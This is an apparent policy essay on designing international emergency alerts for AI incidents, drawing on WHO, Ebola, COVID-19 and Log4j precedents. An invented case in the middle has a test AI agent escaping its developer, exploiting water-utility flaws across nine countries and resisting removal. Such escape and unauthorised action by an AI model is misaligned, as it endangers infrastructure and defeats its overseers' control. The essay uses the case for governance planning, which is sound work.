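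Countries can ignore the World Health Organization's emergency recommendations, but Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, describes the WHO's emergency decisions as authoritative points of reference in practice.

Amendments in force since September 19, 2025 added a higher level, the "pandemic emergency". It applies to a communicable disease that is spreading widely, overwhelming health systems and disrupting societies or economies, or is at high risk of doing so. The disease must also require a faster and fairer international response. The amendments require the WHO to help countries get vaccines and other health products, but its recommendations remain non-binding.

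The United States started the process of amending the International Health Regulations, according to *Introductory note to Int'l Health Regulations (2005)* (Burci, 2026). The country and a few others then formally rejected the amendments, mainly on grounds of sovereignty (South Centre, 2025). In January 2026, the United States left the WHO. A government that objects to these rules on disease would probably object more strongly to an international body with power over its AI companies.

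### Did security language help against HIV and Ebola?

In January 2000 the UN Security Council discussed HIV/AIDS as a threat to peace and security, the first time it had debated a disease. In *Should HIV/AIDS be securitized?*, Elbe (2006) argued that calling the epidemic a security threat could bring attention and money, but would also move the response away from civil society and toward armies and intelligence agencies, which can override patients' civil liberties. Governments might help other countries only when it served their own interests, and might pay for treating their soldiers and elites first. Elbe thought securitization theory couldn't settle whether the benefits outweighed these dangers.

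The links between HIV and insecurity were also less clear than the Security Council had claimed, according to *HIV/aids and security* (McInnes, 2006). One of the largest increases in funding relied mainly on a different argument. In 2003 President George W. Bush proposed $15 billion over five years for an Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief, which he called a work of mercy. He used the word "emergency" without naming an enemy or putting the army in charge.

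In September 2014 the Security Council went further over Ebola in West Africa. Resolution 2177 called the outbreak a threat to international peace and security, a phrase the Council normally uses for wars and terrorism, and more than 130 countries co-sponsored it. The UN set up an emergency mission, the United States sent nearly 3,000 soldiers to Liberia to support the response, and China sent military medical staff there. Elbe's concern about a military response partly came true, but the two rival powers sent their forces to fight the same outbreak. The resolution also urged countries to lift travel and border restrictions, but within two months Australia and Canada had stopped issuing visas to people from the worst-hit countries.

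### How did countries respond to the COVID-19 alarm?

The WHO declared COVID-19 a public health emergency of international concern on January 30, 2020, and advised against restrictions on travel and trade. The next day the United States announced that it would bar most foreigners who had recently been in China, and dozens of other countries also restricted travel. By late April the World Trade Organization had counted 80 countries and customs territories that limited exports of goods such as masks and ventilators.

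Rich countries then bought up vaccines before anyone had finished testing them. In December 2020 the People's Vaccine Alliance, a campaign group, calculated that countries with 14% of the world's people had bought 53% of the doses of the most promising vaccines. The Congressional Research Service's *International Health Regulations Amendments* links the new rules on fairness to poorer countries' struggle to get vaccines.

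Countries also cooperated. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in early January, which let laboratories abroad start work on vaccines. Hospitals in more than 30 countries joined a WHO trial of possible treatments. COVAX, an international scheme for sharing vaccines, aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021. It delivered less than half of that on time, partly because India, home of its main supplier, halted most vaccine exports for months.

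The alarm probably wasn't the main cause of either reaction. Many export curbs came in March, when the virus was spreading in the countries that imposed them, and the scientists had published the genome before the WHO declared an emergency. But the episode shows that governments can compete fiercely after an alarm that names no enemy, and can name one themselves. By March President Trump was calling the disease the "Chinese virus".

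### The emergency trap

Officials who can declare emergencies may have reasons to declare more of them. Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen (2014), in *WHO decides on the exception?*, call this the "emergency trap". Their account starts with SARS, a dangerous form of pneumonia that spread from China in 2002 and 2003. The WHO issued travel warnings without a mandate and broke with custom by publicly criticizing China for suppressing information. SARS killed fewer than 1,000 people, governments regarded the response as a success, and in 2005 they wrote new emergency powers into the International Health Regulations.

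The WHO first used these powers in April 2009 against swine flu. At the time, its definition of a pandemic included enormous numbers of deaths and illnesses. In May it removed severity from the definition, and in June it declared a pandemic, although swine flu was no more severe than seasonal flu. By then 22 European governments had signed contracts to buy vaccines if the WHO declared a pandemic. Eleven of the contracts took effect automatically, and those governments bought large amounts of vaccine they never used.

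The WHO kept the names of nearly all its Emergency Committee members secret until August 2010. Many then turned out to have close ties to drug companies that had profited. A WHO review found no direct evidence that the industry had influenced decisions, but it criticized the secrecy and the handling of conflicts of interest.

Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen suggest that one body should declare an emergency, another should choose the measures, and outsiders should review the decisions afterwards. Kreuder-Sonnen's *International authority and the emergency problematique* (2019) extends the argument to the UN Security Council and the European Union. Farhatiar's *The World Health Organization in Crisis* argues that the WHO presented COVID-19 as a global security threat to justify wider authority.

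The risk is real but easy to exaggerate. The WHO declared only eight public health emergencies of international concern between 2009 and 2024, and critics have also accused it of acting too late, notably over Ebola in 2014.

### Why AI is harder than disease

A dangerous AI capability may give an advantage to the country that has it, unlike a pathogen. In 2020 governments competed for masks and vaccines, not for the COVID-19 virus itself. If an alarm describes an AI system that can break into any water utility, some people who hear it will want that system.

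Even in health, countries hold back information that has commercial value. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples with the WHO after learning that an Australian company had used one to develop a vaccine that Indonesians might not be able to afford. Governments settled the dispute in 2011 by agreeing that companies using such samples would contribute vaccines, money or other help. Countries may therefore share AI incident data more readily if they get something in return, such as early access to security fixes.

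Nuclear accidents are an intermediate case, because power plants and weapons share materials and expertise. Soviet officials at first kept quiet about the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986. Five months later, governments agreed on a convention that requires prompt notice of accidents whose radiation could cross borders. A country has to report facts such as the time, the place and the likely spread of the radiation. It doesn't have to report accidents with nuclear weapons, although the five main nuclear powers promised to do so. The convention's negotiators got a useful warning system without first settling how much each country would reveal about its weapons.

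Some AI incidents also resemble disease outbreaks more than weapons. An agent that copies itself and follows nobody's instructions is of little use to any government, though the methods that produced it might be useful.

### One incident, two announcements

Suppose an American company called Larkfield (this example is invented) is testing an AI agent. The agent escapes, finds three unknown flaws in the software that water utilities use to run pumps remotely, and spreads to utilities in nine countries. Nobody is hurt, but engineers can't remove it. An international alert office could make either of these announcements:

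> **Announcement A:** An AI agent built by the American company Larkfield has escaped and entered water utilities in nine countries. Working alone, it found three previously unknown security flaws in six hours, which no other known system can do. This is an international AI emergency.

> **Announcement B:** Harmful software is spreading among water utilities in nine countries. Utilities should switch pumps to manual control, turn off remote access and install today's security update. Governments should report infections to the alert office. This alert expires in 14 days unless renewed.

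A rival's defense ministry would learn from Announcement A that the feat is possible, how long it took and which company to spy on, while an engineer at an infected utility would learn nothing useful. The ministry might fund a similar agent, and American officials might classify Larkfield's work to protect it.

Announcement B tells the engineer what to do and gives the ministry much less to envy. But it leaves out so much that other AI companies wouldn't know to check their own agents, and a rival government might think the United States had attacked its water supply. In the race model, states also become more careful if they think a careless system is more likely to end in disaster, but Announcement B gives them no evidence of that.

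The office could fix much of this by adding one sentence that describes the failure without describing what the agent accomplished: "The software is an AI agent that its developer can no longer control, and other developers should suspend similar agents until they have checked their safeguards."

The secrecy wouldn't last, since security researchers would examine the agent and reporters would probably identify Larkfield within days. But utilities would have those days to protect themselves, and diplomats would have them to explain the accident before the argument about who is ahead begins.

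### What has been proposed so far?

*The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency*, by the legal scholar Jon Truby, proposes the closest equivalent to a WHO alarm for AI. Truby defines an AI emergency as an extraordinary event that risks severe harm across borders and that no country can handle alone. The definition includes events in which officials only suspect that AI is involved, because waiting for proof could waste the first few hours. Truby wants the United Nations to house the system, with a coordinator who can quickly bring governments together.

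In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) use eight criteria to sort incidents into three groups: those that need international coordination, those that need only an alert, and those that need no international response. They tried the criteria on ten incidents and placed five in the first group, two in the second and three in the third.

Other proposals cover parts of the problem:

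| Proposal | Who would use it | Design choices it includes |
|---|---|---|
| **Truby** | All countries, through the UN | Risk framing, a severity scale, protective measures agreed in advance |
| **Gomez and colleagues** | Governments deciding whether to escalate | Graded responses, some of them before any harm occurs |
| **IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*** | The United States and China | Direct notification, shared definitions, consultation after incidents |
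| **IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*** | National AI safety authorities | Separating safety from strategic competition, tripwires and contingency plans agreed in advance |
| ***AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025)** | One government and its AI companies | Rapid notice to a government agency, which coordinates containment |

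IAPS is an American think tank, and IDAIS stands for the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Truby wants emergency powers to be lawful, proportionate and open to review, but proposes neither an end date for them nor a limit on what an alert may reveal about a capability. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* (Gomez and Machado, 2026) explains when governments should escalate an incident, but not what they should announce.

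### What should the alarm say?

If an alarm uses risk framing and names no enemy, defense ministries have less reason to take over the response. The Ebola resolution shows that even the Security Council can raise an alarm this way. But the alert office would control only its own words, as the WHO found in 2020. Risk framing would also be misleading if the incident were a deliberate attack.

The United States may also want a different framing, one based on national security. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 it proposed an alert system for AI incidents that count as national security threats. Limiting alerts to such threats might prevent trivial ones, but it would also mean that every alert was labeled a security matter.

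Withholding details about the capability gives rivals less to copy. Security researchers already do something similar with software flaws, usually telling the software's maker first and publishing the details once a fix exists or a deadline, often 90 days, has passed. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), competing AI companies have also agreed to share vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern" with each other through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. This shows that rivals will promise private disclosure, but it is unclear how much they use the arrangement.

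Withholding details makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the alarm is justified. Other laboratories may also repeat a mistake they don't know enough about. A sensible compromise would be to tell developers which safeguard failed while withholding the methods that made the agent so capable.

### Who should hear first, and who should declare?

A private call to rival governments before the public announcement could help them tell an accident from an attack. The WHO's confidentiality rules are a precedent, but they protect the reporting country from other governments, whereas an AI warning would have to reach a rival quickly. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, from IAPS, suggests a lightweight but formal arrangement for such notices and says it may be more feasible than it looks.

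Private warnings can be useful but politically difficult. In 2021, an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba discovered a severe flaw in Log4j, free software used across the internet, and privately told the American foundation that maintains it. The maintainers began working on a fix before the flaw became public. But China's industry ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months, reportedly because the company hadn't promptly told it about the flaw. Governments may want to hear first because knowing about an unfixed flaw helps with spying as well as defense.

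Companies also need a reason to report their failures. The Future Society (2026), an AI governance nonprofit, lists the difficulty of encouraging disclosure among its main findings. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI reduces one obstacle by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The Frontier Model Forum (2026) points out that companies can also brief governments informally about a worrying capability before any incident occurs.

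If the United States and China declared an emergency together, neither could easily dismiss it as the other's trick. Their domestic rules offer some common ground. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* notes that California, New York and China all expect AI developers to report serious incidents quickly.

But a joint declaration gives each side a veto. Before 2005 the WHO could issue recommendations only after a country reported an outbreak, and countries often stayed silent to protect their prestige or trade. A UN official could act without both governments' consent, but might then lack authority. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said of the September agreement that dialogue must not drift toward "global governance". Chatham House (2026), a British think tank, sees a basic conflict between national advantage and cooperation in the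 leading AI countries. It also warns that crisis responses fragment or stall when people contest the authority of those in charge.

One compromise, modeled on the WHO's 48-hour rule, would give the two governments a short period to declare an emergency together. If they couldn't agree, a technical office could publish protective advice without blaming anyone or ordering anyone to stop. Regional bodies could also act on their own. In 2024, Africa's public health agency declared a continental emergency over mpox before the WHO issued its global alert (Global Strategy Lab, *Who Has the Power to Declare a Global Health Emergency?*).

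### What should follow the alarm?

With graded levels, officials can respond to a small incident without calling it a catastrophe. The EU code, for example, gives developers two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. But people may dispute any boundary between levels, and the swine flu case shows the risk of changing a definition during an emergency. An AI scale would therefore need criteria set in advance and a public procedure for changing them.

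Gomez and colleagues want three kinds of incident to trigger escalation before anyone confirms harm: a model that helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, stolen model weights, and a developer's loss of control. They point out that California's law counts stolen weights as a critical incident only if the theft leads to death, injury or property damage, and the developer may never see that harm. They are right that waiting for harm could be too late. But before harm occurs, most of the available information is about what the model can do, so an early public alert is especially likely to push other states to speed up. The lowest alert level should probably be private, with a public alarm once people outside government need to act.

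Governments may find it easier to agree on emergency measures in advance, before anyone knows whose model will fail. During a crisis, each will suspect that the others' proposals are designed to win an advantage. Truby's list of measures includes slowing high-risk AI services and switching critical infrastructure to manual control. The United States and China could also agree to both pause similar experiments after a serious loss of control, since a pause in only one country would help the other catch up.

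Such measures can take effect too automatically, as the vaccine contracts did in 2009, so they could start with short, reversible steps and require a further decision before anything more expensive. A pause in research would also be much harder to check than a water utility's switch to manual control. Chatham House suggests drafting crisis plans now and leaving disputes about enforcement and sovereignty until later, because crises speed up existing procedures but rarely create new ones. This may produce a plan quickly, but it postpones deciding whether the measures would bind anyone.

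An end date would make it harder for an emergency to become permanent. The WHO's three-month limit on its advice is a good start, but the WHO can keep renewing the advice, and its polio emergency, declared in 2014, was still in force eleven years later. For AI, renewing restrictions on development could require both governments to agree, while safety advice could continue for as long as the hazard lasted. A government might wait for the restrictions to expire, so the end date should depend partly on whether developers have fixed the fault.

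### Would people ignore a soft alarm?

A calm announcement may not prompt governments to act. Many made little use of the weeks after the WHO's COVID-19 declaration. An independent panel later called February 2020 a "lost month", and some governments acted decisively only after March 11, when the director-general described the outbreak as a pandemic. The word "pandemic" had no extra legal force at the time, but it got more attention than "public health emergency of international concern".

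An alarm can be urgent without naming an enemy. After the Log4j flaw became public, the American cybersecurity agency gave other federal agencies six days to update or disconnect vulnerable systems. The order stressed the danger without blaming a rival country. An international office couldn't give such orders, so each government would have to decide in advance which of its agencies would turn an alert into instructions. Unless governments did this, stronger language might frighten the public without protecting any water utilities.

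Officials may still be tempted to invoke a rival state to get money. Funding emergency teams through ordinary budgets would reduce that temptation, because officials wouldn't have to win support for them during a crisis.

### Would withheld detail breed suspicion?

Secrecy could also make a rival suspect that an accident was a cover for an attack or a secret weapons program. The WHO's experience in 2009 suggests treating secrecy about a hazard separately from secrecy about the decision to declare an emergency. An AI alert office could withhold a dangerous method while publishing its advisers' names and financial interests, the criteria they used and any dissenting opinions. It could release a fuller account once developers had fixed the fault. Aviation rules offer a precedent for this kind of review because they require investigators to study near misses without assigning blame.

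During the emergency, a small panel of experts from both countries could examine the withheld evidence. This might reassure their governments, but each side's experts would also learn things that could help its own laboratories. The experts might also disagree about the same data, as American and Soviet scientists did over nuclear tests in 1959. The panel would therefore need to answer narrow questions, such as whether the agent is still spreading and whether the update stops it, rather than rule on how dangerous AI is in general.

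A warning is also less suspicious if its recipients are used to hearing from the sender. Operators of the hotline between Washington and Moscow tested it every hour, and the Americans sent passages from Shakespeare and Mark Twain. Regular exercises between AI incident teams could build similar familiarity, including false alarms that both sides know are drills.
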